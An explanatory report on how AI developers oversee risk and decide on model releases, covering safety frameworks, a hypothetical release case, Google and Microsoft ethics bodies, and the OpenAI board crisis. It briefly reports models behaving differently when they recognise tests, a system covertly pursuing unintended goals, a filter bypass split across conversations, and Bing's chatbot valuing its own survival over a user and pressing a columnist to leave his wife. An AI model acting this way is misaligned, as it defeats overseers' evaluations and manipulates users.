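# How AI developers oversee risk and decide on model releases, and how experience has changed their rules

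## What an oversight structure does and who takes part in it

A foundation model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that people then adapt to many uses. Before a developer releases such a model outside the company, someone has to judge whether it is safe enough, and someone (perhaps the same person) has to decide whether to release it. An oversight structure is the set of people, committees and written rules through which a company does this. Its oversight bodies are the people and groups with a formal role in assessing, approving, reviewing or blocking the company's decisions about risk. They range from an advisory group of senior staff to a committee of the board of directors or a trust with no financial stake in the company.

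Most of the leading developers publish a safety framework, a policy on severe risks that states what the company tests for, what safeguards follow and who decides. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, that triggers stronger safeguards or a higher level of approval once a model reaches it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers use thresholds in different ways. Under some frameworks, development or release stops when a model reaches a threshold, while under others work continues with stricter safeguards at each higher threshold.

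### Why the product team does not judge alone

The people who built a model know it better than anyone, so it makes sense to include them in assessing it. But their incentives favor releasing it, and any blind spot they had while building it will probably recur in their tests. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) therefore recommends separate management for development and for testing, so that the testers can correct the developers' course.

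US bank regulators have a similar principle for the statistical models that banks use. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three agencies issued in April 2026, calls it "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the expertise to find a fault, enough independence to report it and enough standing to get it fixed. The guidance excludes generative AI, so it is only an analogy here. The regulators also hold that the quality of a validation depends more on how rigorous the review is than on where the reviewers sit in the organisation.

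Oversight matters all the more because test results don't settle whether a model should be released. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), test conditions differ from real use, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the report finds no established way to validate a developer's decision before release. In aviation, by contrast, Ziosi and colleagues note that the US regulator, not the manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

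### What there is to decide

When deciding on a release, the company can make the model available to everyone, release it with conditions such as filters and usage limits, restrict it to some users (for example, vetted laboratories), or delay it until the safeguards improve. It can also withdraw the model after launch.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary tool that independent experts developed to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits companies that sign it to proceed with a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, then add safeguards and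 assess it again.

Withdrawing a model works only while the company controls it. Once the company publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone can keep a copy, so controlling the risk depends almost entirely on the decision before release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore calls for the most intensive testing, plus a third-party audit, when an open model would exceed the best closed ones.

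A model can also do harm before anyone outside the company has used it. Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, before or without public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) emphasises that the most advanced systems will run inside the companies first, and the dangers it examines include a system that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. If a developer checks a model only at public release, the model may already have been in internal use for months.

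### Five roles, and one model that passes through them

Oversight of a release involves five roles:

- **Assess:** test the model and its safeguards, and write down the results.
- **Recommend:** weigh those results and advise on what to do.
- **Decide:** commit the company to a course of action.
- **Review:** check whether the decision fits the evidence and the company's own rules.
- **Overrule:** reverse the decision or order a different one.

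One person can hold several of these roles, and companies' published policies assign them differently. In most of the twelve frameworks that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined, the chief executive keeps substantial discretion over whether to go ahead.

In a hypothetical example, a developer has trained a model called Heron. An assessment team tests Heron for three weeks and cannot rule out that it has reached the company's threshold for biological weapons. The framework then requires a filter that blocks dangerous requests. The team attacks the filter and finds one way around it, which the engineers then block. The team's report describes what could still go wrong even with the filter, account checks and monitoring in place. This remaining risk is called the residual risk.

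An advisory group of five senior staff reads the report. The head of product argues that releasing Heron would add little danger because a competitor already sells a model with the same biological knowledge and a weaker filter. This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk a model adds to that already posed by other developers' models. The group is only partly persuaded. It recommends release on the conditions that the filter stays on for everyone and that only vetted institutions get the tools for planning laboratory work. The chief executive agrees and sets a release date.

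A committee of the board then reviews the decision. One member asks whether anybody retested the filter after the patch, and learns that nobody did. The committee overrules the chief executive only on the launch date, and Heron launches a week late, after the retest.

### The trouble with comparing yourself to competitors

Companies do use the head of product's argument. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with a published framework in October 2025 referred to competitors' models in this way. The argument has some merit, because marginal risk is generally easier to measure than the absolute risk of a rare catastrophe, and a costly safeguard may achieve little if competitors already sell the same help.

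But the company has to know that the competitor's model is as capable and has weaker safeguards, and outsiders can rarely verify either. Some harms also grow with the number of users. For example, a second model that gives bad mental health advice reaches people the first did not. Each company may also accept a small increase in risk over the last competitor's release, and the next company then measures from that higher level. Williams and colleagues doubt that an aviation company could persuade its regulator to relax safety measures by pointing out that a competitor had caused more deaths.

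The choice of baseline therefore matters a lot. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) distinguishes marginal risk from a static standard, which a developer fixes at one point in time. A static standard does not allow more risk as riskier models come onto the market, but a company that keeps to one may have to hold back a model while its competitors sell theirs.

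### Three lines of defence

Banks and other regulated firms often divide these responsibilities into three lines of defence. The first line consists of the units that take risks, which at an AI developer are the research and product teams. The second line, which includes Heron's assessment team and advisory group, checks and challenges the first. The third line is internal audit, which reports to the board. An auditor would check whether the company tests its models the way its framework requires and whether anyone acts on the results, rather than assess whether Heron is dangerous. Researchers have recommended this structure to AI companies since at least 2022, when *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* applied it to them.

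The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) maintains the standard account of the Three Lines Model. According to the IIA's *Statements of Position*, it replaced its earlier paper on the model on July 8, 2026. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the core structure stayed the same. According to the earlier paper, second-line staff are never fully independent of management, whatever their reporting lines, because they are part of it. At an AI developer, a safety team that answers to the chief executive can check the product team but is poorly placed to check the chief executive.

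The EU Code's Safety and Security Chapter divides responsibilities in a similar way. Under the arrangement it presumes to be sufficient, the executive who monitors risk management must not also run research or product development, and a board committee or another independent body oversees the whole process.

### Does the body have real power?

Titles reveal little about this. Four tests reveal more.

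*Who appoints and removes its members?* Members of an advisory group take a personal risk each time they object if the chief executive can replace them at will. For this reason, the IIA's paper makes the board responsible for hiring and firing the chief auditor.

How well an oversight body works depends partly on what information it receives and when. Heron's committee noticed the missing retest because it had the full report before launch day. It would have missed the gap if it had received only a two-page summary on the morning of the launch. Internal auditors are supposed to have unrestricted access to people and data, and to meet with the board without management present.

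An oversight body might be able to block a public release but not training or internal deployment. It also matters whether a launch needs the body's approval or goes ahead unless the body steps in, because that determines what happens if the body does nothing.

*What staff and time does the oversight body have?* A committee of five executives with other jobs cannot rerun three weeks of tests in an afternoon. The EU Code asks companies to give the people responsible for risk adequate staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power is easy to overlook, but nobody can test a large model without it.

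An oversight body can pass all four tests on paper and never stop anything. This may be because management anticipates its objections and fixes problems early, or because its members are unwilling to oppose management. Unless outsiders know of a case in which the body used its power, they have little evidence to tell which explanation is right.

### Three reviewers and one test report

Adding reviewers looks like a cheap way to make a structure safer. How much it helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes.

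Suppose three reviewers examine Heron and each has a probability of 0.2 of missing a certain defect. If they err independently, the probability that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 1 in 125. If they all rely on the same test report and miss the defect only when the report omits it, they miss it together. The probability of that is near 0.2, or 1 in 5, so the three reviews protect the company roughly as much as one would.

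When reviewers rely on the same report, even a small chance that it omits a defect makes them several times more likely to all miss it. Suppose the report omits the defect with probability 0.05, and each of three reviewers independently overlooks it with probability 0.158 when it is included. Each reviewer then misses the defect about 20% of the time, since 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158 ≈ 0.2. All three miss it with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158³ ≈ 0.054, nearly seven times the 0.2³ = 0.008 expected if their misses were fully independent. A fourth reader of the same report would lower this only to about 0.051. A second team with different tests could lower it much more, because it might catch what the report omits.

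The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends layers of safeguards for the same reason. The layers have to be independent for this to work. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test especially undermines that independence, since everyone who reads the results sees the same good behaviour.

### What happens after launch

No assessment finds every problem, and a model's risks change as people connect it to new tools and use it in new ways. A working oversight structure therefore needs a feedback loop in which people detect a problem, escalate it to someone with authority, investigate the cause, change the rule that allowed it, and check that the change works.

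Six weeks after Heron's launch, an outside researcher shows that a user can get past the filter by splitting a dangerous request across several conversations. The engineer who receives the report passes it to the company's risk officer the same day. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists ways a company can respond short of shutdown, such as restricting particular users, limiting how often they can use the model, and removing features or permitted uses. Heron's developer stops the model from answering biology questions from unvetted accounts while it investigates. It finds that the assessment team had only tested attacks on the filter within a single conversation.

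The company now reconsiders the release decision, and the five roles take part again. The assessment team tests Heron against the new attack, the advisory group recommends keeping the restriction, the chief executive agrees, and the board committee reviews the decision and lets it stand. The company also changes its rule to require testing every future model against attacks spread over several conversations. A month later, a different team checks whether the new tests catch what the old ones missed. A busy company could easily skip this check because the emergency is over by then.

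Much of this depends on work done before an incident. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) puts preparation first in its response cycle, followed by monitoring, execution and recovery. It also lists potential harm to the company among the disincentives to act, which is a good reason to decide in advance what will trigger a restriction.

Under the EU Code, a company must update its report on a model when it has grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. An incident can provide such grounds, as can a near miss, further training, new tools or a better testing method. If the company is deliberately changing the model, it must finish the new assessment before it puts the changed version on the market.

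Outsiders see only parts of the loop. The EU's AI Office sees the most because it receives the reports that the Code requires. Signatories must send it a first report within two days if their model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within five for a serious cybersecurity breach and within ten for a death. They must also send an analysis of the root cause, at the latest in the final report, which is due 60 days after the company resolves the incident. The public gets summaries where these are necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and companies may remove sensitive commercial information from them. Internal deployment is even harder to observe. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that governments and the public generally lack basic visibility into it. In Heron's case, a customer would notice that biology questions had stopped working and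 might read a short notice about an improved filter, but would probably never learn that the board committee had held up the launch for a week, or why.

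## Ethics boards and responsible AI offices, 2016 to 2022

Large technology companies began setting up oversight bodies for AI years before ChatGPT. They worried mainly about face recognition, biased decisions and military contracts, rather than the severe risks covered by today's safety frameworks, but they already had to decide who could overrule a product team.

### Google's principles and the people who applied them

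In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a deal to supply the Pentagon with AI for analysing drone footage. Google then decided not to pursue the relationship and wrote its AI Principles, according to ITPro's *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI*. The principles set out seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of application Google promised not to build, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms.

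The principles were too general to settle individual cases, so Google also needed reviewers. Six months later it described three groups of them. A responsible innovation team, which included social scientists, ethicists and lawyers, made the first assessment. Senior experts from across the parent company, Alphabet, advised on the technology, and a council of senior executives handled the hardest cases. By then Google had completed more than 100 reviews. Most projects fitted the principles and some needed changes. Google held back a few products, including a general-purpose face recognition service that other companies could have built into their own software.

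According to Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update*, the executive council could significantly change a project or stop it. It decided, for example, that Google would not publish the code of its text-to-speech models because people might misuse them. But its members were senior product, research and business executives, so it was not independent of management.

The best documented refusal came from lower in the company. In 2019 a review committee in Google's cloud business considered products for judging whether people deserve credit and concluded that, with the technology and data of the time, they could disadvantage people by gender or race. It reaffirmed this in 2020. A second committee, made up of four senior executives who all had to agree, reviewed custom contracts and turned down many proposals involving creditworthiness. The cloud business then paused all custom work in this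 area, and the pause was still in force when Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* came out. The reviewers did stop a line of business, although the only account of it is Google's own.

### Nine days of outside advice

On March 26, 2019, Google's chief legal officer, Kent Walker, announced a council of eight outside advisers in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). The members included a philosopher, a behavioural economist and a former US diplomat, and Walker planned four meetings that year. The council could review projects and write reports but could not veto anything, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an “AI council” to head off controversy* (2019).

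Critics objected to two members. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and had opposed LGBTQ rights. Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company, and her appointment came soon after the controversy over Project Maven. Time reported that within a week one invitee had declined to join and Google staff had organised a petition against another. Google dissolved the council on April 4 and promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions.

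The council had no authority, so Google's executives still made the decisions after it ended. Outside advice on single projects seems to have had more effect. For example, Google hired the nonprofit Business for Social Responsibility to assess a tool that recognises celebrities in video. The nonprofit warned that customers could repurpose the tool for surveillance. The product team adopted its recommendations, which included selling only to vetted customers and letting celebrities opt out. However, a company that hires consultants for single projects also chooses which projects they review.

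### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's departure

In 2020 the conflict was about research rather than a product. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, had written a paper with colleagues about the ethics of large language models, the kind later used in ChatGPT. *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher may have come down to this* (Kahn, 2020) reported that Google asked her to withdraw it. She left that December, saying that Google had fired her, while Google told employees that she had resigned. More than 1,200 employees signed a letter objecting to "unprecedented research censorship", according to Insurance Journal's *AI Ethics Scholar's Exit Adds to Google's Employment Practices Woes* (2020).

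Research management, not the ethics team, had authority over the paper. Fortune (2020) reported that Gebru called the review opaque and irregular, and that the letter asked Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, and others involved in rejecting the paper to explain to the team how they had reached the decision. By the tests for real power, the team had expertise but no protection from the managers whose products it criticised.

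Afterwards, in February 2021, Google put its responsible AI teams under one vice president, Marian Croak, who would report to Dean, according to Fortune (2021). Google also changed how it reviewed research papers to make the process more consistent and transparent, and appointed human resources specialists to review certain sensitive departures. These changes addressed how managers treat researchers but gave the ethics team no say over launches.

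According to the same progress update, the executive council decided in 2021 that research on large language models could continue cautiously, but that Google should not launch one without a full review under the principles. Google had asked Gebru to withdraw a paper on these models a year earlier, but there is no evidence that the dispute led to the rule.

Little of this structure survives in its original form. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reported that the responsible innovation team lost its founder, Jen Gennai, in a restructuring that moved 90% of its staff to trust and safety. This appears to have happened in early 2024, based on OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. In 2025, Google revised its principles and dropped the list of applications it would not pursue.

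According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the company now also has a separate safety framework, and a launch review forum at its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, approves model releases. In August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) described plans for another reorganisation, which would move a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and closer to the company's lobbyists. Some inside the company feared that this would make the team less independent and worse at spotting risks in new models.

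### Microsoft's committee, office and standard

Microsoft started earlier and separated advice from administration. Eric Horvitz, who directed Microsoft Research, and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded the Aether committee in 2016. The name stands for "AI and ethics in engineering and research". Aether advised senior leadership and, according to Horvitz's website, helped set up the Office of Responsible AI in 2019, which administers the company's rules. According to Microsoft's training material, the Senior Leadership Team makes the final decision in the most sensitive cases.

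The review of sensitive uses connected these bodies. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes the procedure, which begins when an employee submits a proposed use through a central tool. A "Responsible AI Champ", a member of staff with this extra duty, gathers the facts with the office and the product team, assesses how the system could affect people, and looks for guidance in past cases. If past cases offer none, or if the case needs more expertise, the Champ takes it to an Aether working group. Microsoft and Google used earlier decisions as precedents, so one refusal could affect many later products.

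Microsoft's limits on its face-analysis software are the clearest example of a restriction. On June 21, 2022, the company published its Responsible AI Standard, a 27-page set of requirements for its own teams. It also announced that it would retire features that guessed a person's emotions, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair or makeup from an image. Fortune (2022) reported that Natasha Crampton, the chief responsible AI officer, presented this change as a requirement of the new standard. A product manager who wanted to keep the emotion feature would therefore have had to argue against a company rule as well as a reviewer.

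Microsoft continued to offer face recognition, but under a policy called Limited Access, new customers had to apply and state their intended use. Existing customers had a year to get approval, and those without it would lose access from June 30, 2023. The approval requirement also covered some tools for synthetic voices and for recognising speakers, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition*. Microsoft kept the retired technology in Seeing AI, an app that describes the world to people with visual impairments, presumably because the benefit there was much clearer.

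This was a real restriction on a commercial product, but it came late. Microsoft was already selling the features, and existing customers could keep using the emotion feature for another year, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft to Limit Access to its Facial Recognition Technologies*. Microsoft also faced outside pressure. Joy Buolamwini and Gebru had published an audit of bias in commercial face analysis, including Microsoft's, in 2018, and lawmakers in the United States and Europe were considering legal limits. It is hard to know whether the internal review would have reached the same result without this pressure.

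Microsoft has kept more of its structure than Google has. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* says that in 2024 the company reviewed every flagship model before adding it to its Azure OpenAI Service, and that a Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies team still advised on risky applications. Microsoft had also shared a Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI since at least 2022.

### OpenAI's staged release and case-by-case approval

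OpenAI, which was much smaller, experimented with releasing a model in stages. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading or abusive text. It first published a version less than a tenth of that size, then two larger ones in May and August. It released the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

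The delay gave outside researchers time to study the smaller versions and work on detecting machine-written text. It could not keep the capability out of circulation for long, because two graduate students published their own replica of the full model in August, three months before OpenAI released the original. OpenAI also could not take back any version once it had published the weights.

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, it kept the weights private and let developers use the model through its servers. Developers had to apply for access, and OpenAI reviewed each app built on the model before it could go live. OpenAI could therefore see how people used the model and cut off their access, which it could not do with GPT-2. In 2022, OpenAI wrote that it had worried a lot about disinformation, while the misuse it found included spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play.

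OpenAI loosened the controls as it learned. It ended the waiting list in November 2021. A year later, shortly before ChatGPT, it stopped requiring developers to register their applications and relied on monitoring instead. Monitoring is easier to scale than reading every proposal, but it often catches harmful uses only after they have begun.

### What the people doing this work reported

Most of this history comes from the companies, but three studies interviewed staff: *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019), *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020), and *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023).

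| Study | Sample | Method | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | 17 people responsible for ethics, or personally committed to it, at companies with over 1,000 employees | Interviews and fieldwork | Companies fit ethics into their existing habits instead of questioning those habits |
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 people at 19 organisations, 21 of them in the United States | Interviews, then a workshop | Most organisations act only under outside pressure |
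| Ali and colleagues | 25 people, mostly current or former ethics workers | Interviews and about 40 hours of observation at talks and industry events | Ethics workers lack authority and depend on persuasion |

The people Ali and colleagues interviewed rarely described open hostility from product teams, which liked the idea of ethics but had launch dates to meet. The researchers found that product managers controlled the time and money, and that their teams often asked for a review only after training the model, when a major change would delay the launch. One director saw no need to consult his company's fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company's algorithms for racial bias. The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew at large firms whether their companies had a responsible AI team. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team.

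Employees working on responsible AI lacked authority, so they looked for arguments that would persuade managers. Warning of bad publicity was the most effective, and some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed would ask in meetings what would happen if the investigative newsroom ProPublica found out. One informant made the business case to Metcalf and colleagues, saying that ethics never makes money but "can save you a lot of money". Eleven of the 26 people in Rakova and colleagues' study did responsible AI work in their own time. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model that was about to be released.

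Frequent reorganisations made persuasion harder, because they broke up the relationships it relied on. One intern told Ali and colleagues about having three bosses in three months. A few interviewees had a better experience, at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of a project and sent sensitive uses to a committee for approval. This closely resembles Microsoft's process, but the study keeps the companies anonymous.

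The people interviewed may not be representative. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. Rakova and colleagues found participants through referrals from earlier ones. People with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, or those who saw the worst cases may have been bound by the strictest agreements, so the direction of the bias is unclear. Because the participants are anonymous, readers can't check their accounts against a company's published process or tell whether the three studies interviewed some of the same people.

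Interviews also cannot show how often a review stopped a launch. Metcalf and colleagues point out that companies rarely talk about products they chose not to launch, so an ethics team's greatest successes may be invisible. Google's published refusals provide some evidence, but Google chose which ones to publish.

Participants in Rakova and colleagues' workshop wanted people at many levels to have a veto, from individual employees with whistleblower protection up to oversight committees and board members. They cared most that nobody could overrule a decision to stop. The companies had built nothing like this by 2022. Google's external council and Aether could only advise. Senior executives made the final decisions at Google and Microsoft, and neither company had published a rule that let anyone below the board of directors block a launch those executives wanted.

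## Release boards and the OpenAI board crisis, 2023 to 2024

When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, OpenAI had two oversight bodies that looked stronger than anything inside Google or Microsoft. One was a release board it shared with Microsoft, and the other was its own board of directors, which could dismiss the chief executive. Within a year, Microsoft had tested a model without the release board's approval, and the directors had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him five days later.

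Much of the detail comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. The case went to trial in 2026, and former executives and directors testified.

### A release board shared by two companies

Microsoft had been OpenAI's partner since 2019. It supplied the computers OpenAI used to train its models, and it built those models into its own products. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described how the companies' joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) reviewed the models. The two companies set up the procedure in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. A model that reached a threshold needed a review before its first release or before it went into a product.

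For each review, staff documented the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. The evidence included adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and sometimes evaluations by outsiders. Microsoft then reviewed each product separately, because it could add safeguards such as filters at that stage.

By October 2023 the DSB had reviewed several models, but Microsoft named only GPT-4. Microsoft did not name the DSB's members or explain what happened when it and OpenAI disagreed. Helen Toner, an OpenAI director at the time, later testified that the DSB's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over the years, according to Lopatto (2026).

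In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times about the test. Microsoft first denied that the test had involved GPT-4 and later confirmed it. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, gave a similar account at the trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026), the test was one of the warning signs that led the directors to dismiss Altman.

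The directors seem to have learned of it by chance. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that an employee mentioned it to one of them in a hallway, after a six-hour board meeting in which Altman had not brought it up. Hagey also reported that Altman had told the directors the DSB had approved three contested additions to GPT-4, but that when Toner asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one.

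A release board can only review what people bring to it. Microsoft had both the model and the servers, so it could start a test whether or not the DSB had met. Staff were required to get the DSB's approval, but there is no sign that a technical lock enforced this rule.

### Bing's chatbot in February 2023

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft opened a preview of a new Bing chatbot to people on a waiting list. It ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI did not release under that name until March. Microsoft said its staff and OpenAI had tested the underlying model extensively, and that a separate team had tested the finished product in many rounds. Some testers attacked it, while others looked for problems that could come up in ordinary use.

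Users soon found problems anyway. The chatbot insisted to one person that the year was still 2022 and scolded him for disagreeing. It told a student who had published its hidden instructions that it would probably choose its own survival over his. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, talked with it for about two hours, and it told him it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. He published his account on February 16.

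Microsoft had already written that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model. On February 17 it limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 a day. Four days later it raised the limits to six per session and 60 a day, and it raised them further over the following weeks. In its October statement, it listed the cap on session length as one of Bing's safeguards, alongside content filters and a gradual release.

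The cap was crude, but it addressed what Microsoft thought was the cause, and Microsoft could impose it overnight because the model ran on its own servers. It is less clear why the problem was still there at launch. In November 2022 a user had complained on Microsoft's support forum about a rude chatbot called Sydney, the name Roose's chatbot also gave itself. The complaint apparently came from the test in India, which had skipped the DSB. If so, that test had already produced evidence of the fault, and the people who decided on the February launch either never saw it or did not think it serious enough to wait.

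### A nonprofit board over a company with investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors, whose returns it capped. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and the directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, even at the investors' expense. Microsoft was the largest investor but had no seat on the board. In 2023 Microsoft invested another $10 billion under a contract that the directors approved. Shivon Zilis, a director until that year, testified that she had voted for it (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

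Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that she had been cautiously optimistic about this structure because it was meant to withstand pressure from investors. But it worked only if management kept the directors informed, as Piedmont Exedra reported from the trial.

By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for the company. McCauley, Toner and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the website Quora, came from outside. Three other directors, including Zilis, had left earlier that year, which meant that Sutskever and the three outside directors now made up a majority. Sutskever said in a deposition in October 2025 that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it became feasible only once most of the directors were not obviously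 friendly with Altman.

### Five days in November

The outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he wrote them a 52-page memo. It accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email, and only to the three outside directors, because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions if he heard of them.

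The board voted on November 16 to dismiss Altman and announced the decision the next day. It said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. It also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company. Murati became interim chief executive.

Murati was soon asking the directors to justify their decision. She testified that she had wanted Altman to stay and had feared that the company would fall apart, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors either and called the episode "amateur city", as Courthouse News reported.

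Nadella made contingency plans. Within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had done the legal work for a new subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and a large part of OpenAI's staff, according to The American Bazaar. Sutskever testified that OpenAI's directors held a call with the leaders of Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, about a merger that would have put Anthropic's leadership in charge. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

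When Altman asked Murati by text which way things were heading, she answered, "Sam this is very bad," according to Fortune (2026). The directors then replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video site Twitch. More than 750 employees, nearly the whole company, signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* reports trial evidence showing that Murati discussed Altman's possible return with him while privately supporting the decision to remove him.

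Sutskever changed sides and signed the letter. Altman returned as chief executive after five days. Toner and McCauley resigned from the board, and Sutskever lost his seat. D'Angelo stayed on, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined, with Taylor as chair. According to GeekWire, Altman and Microsoft executives had exchanged messages about candidates for the new board while he was out. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat.

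### Competing accounts of the dismissal

The directors said very little at the time. In May 2024 Toner gave a fuller explanation on a podcast. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said that Altman had more than once given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked or what needed to change.

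By then OpenAI had published a different explanation. The new board had hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI released a summary in March 2024 but kept the report itself private. According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that they had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond. Altman rejoined the board when OpenAI announced these findings.

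Toner's account and OpenAI's summary conflict less than they seem to. Toner complained that the directors could not rely on what Altman told them about safety, which is also a breakdown of trust. She did not claim that a particular model was dangerous. But a reader of OpenAI's summary could easily conclude that safety had nothing to do with the dismissal, and the sworn testimony makes that hard to believe.

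The most specific evidence is Murati's testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board (the DSB), as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury*. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no. According to the news site TokenFeed, she checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, and sent the model to the DSB anyway.

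Musk's lawyers gave a more damaging version, saying that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review. Their expert on nonprofit governance, David Schizer, said that if this was true, no board should accept it, even if the model later proved safe. But Sutskever's memo suggests that Murati's story was about the same model. If she did send it for review, the lawyers' version is wrong. Sutskever did not know whether the DSB had reviewed GPT-4 Turbo. He had accepted Murati's account without asking Kwon, and he testified that he had since learned how much firsthand knowledge matters.

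Other witnesses described a longer pattern. Zilis said the directors had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without telling the board. McCauley said the directors had come to doubt what the chief executive told them, and that senior leaders had brought them their own concerns.

None of these witnesses is neutral. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, Murati and Sutskever run competing AI companies, and McCauley was defending her own vote. OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was an attempt to weaken a competitor of Musk's company xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Murati's testimony is still worth taking seriously because she said she had wanted Altman to stay. The jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's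 lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, and Musk said he would appeal. The case was about OpenAI's charitable purpose, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman misled the directors.

### Why the decision did not hold

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and even the law firm that reviewed the dismissal agreed that they had used it properly. But to keep him out, they needed the cooperation of people they did not control.

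Employees deciding whether to sign the letter had to guess what their colleagues would do. Anyone who left while most stayed would give up a job and valuable shares for nothing, but if most left, OpenAI could no longer build new models and its shares would be worth little. Microsoft's offer made leaving much safer because it promised work with the same colleagues on the same technology. Each new signature made a mass departure more likely, which made it easier for the next employee to sign. Employees also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt.

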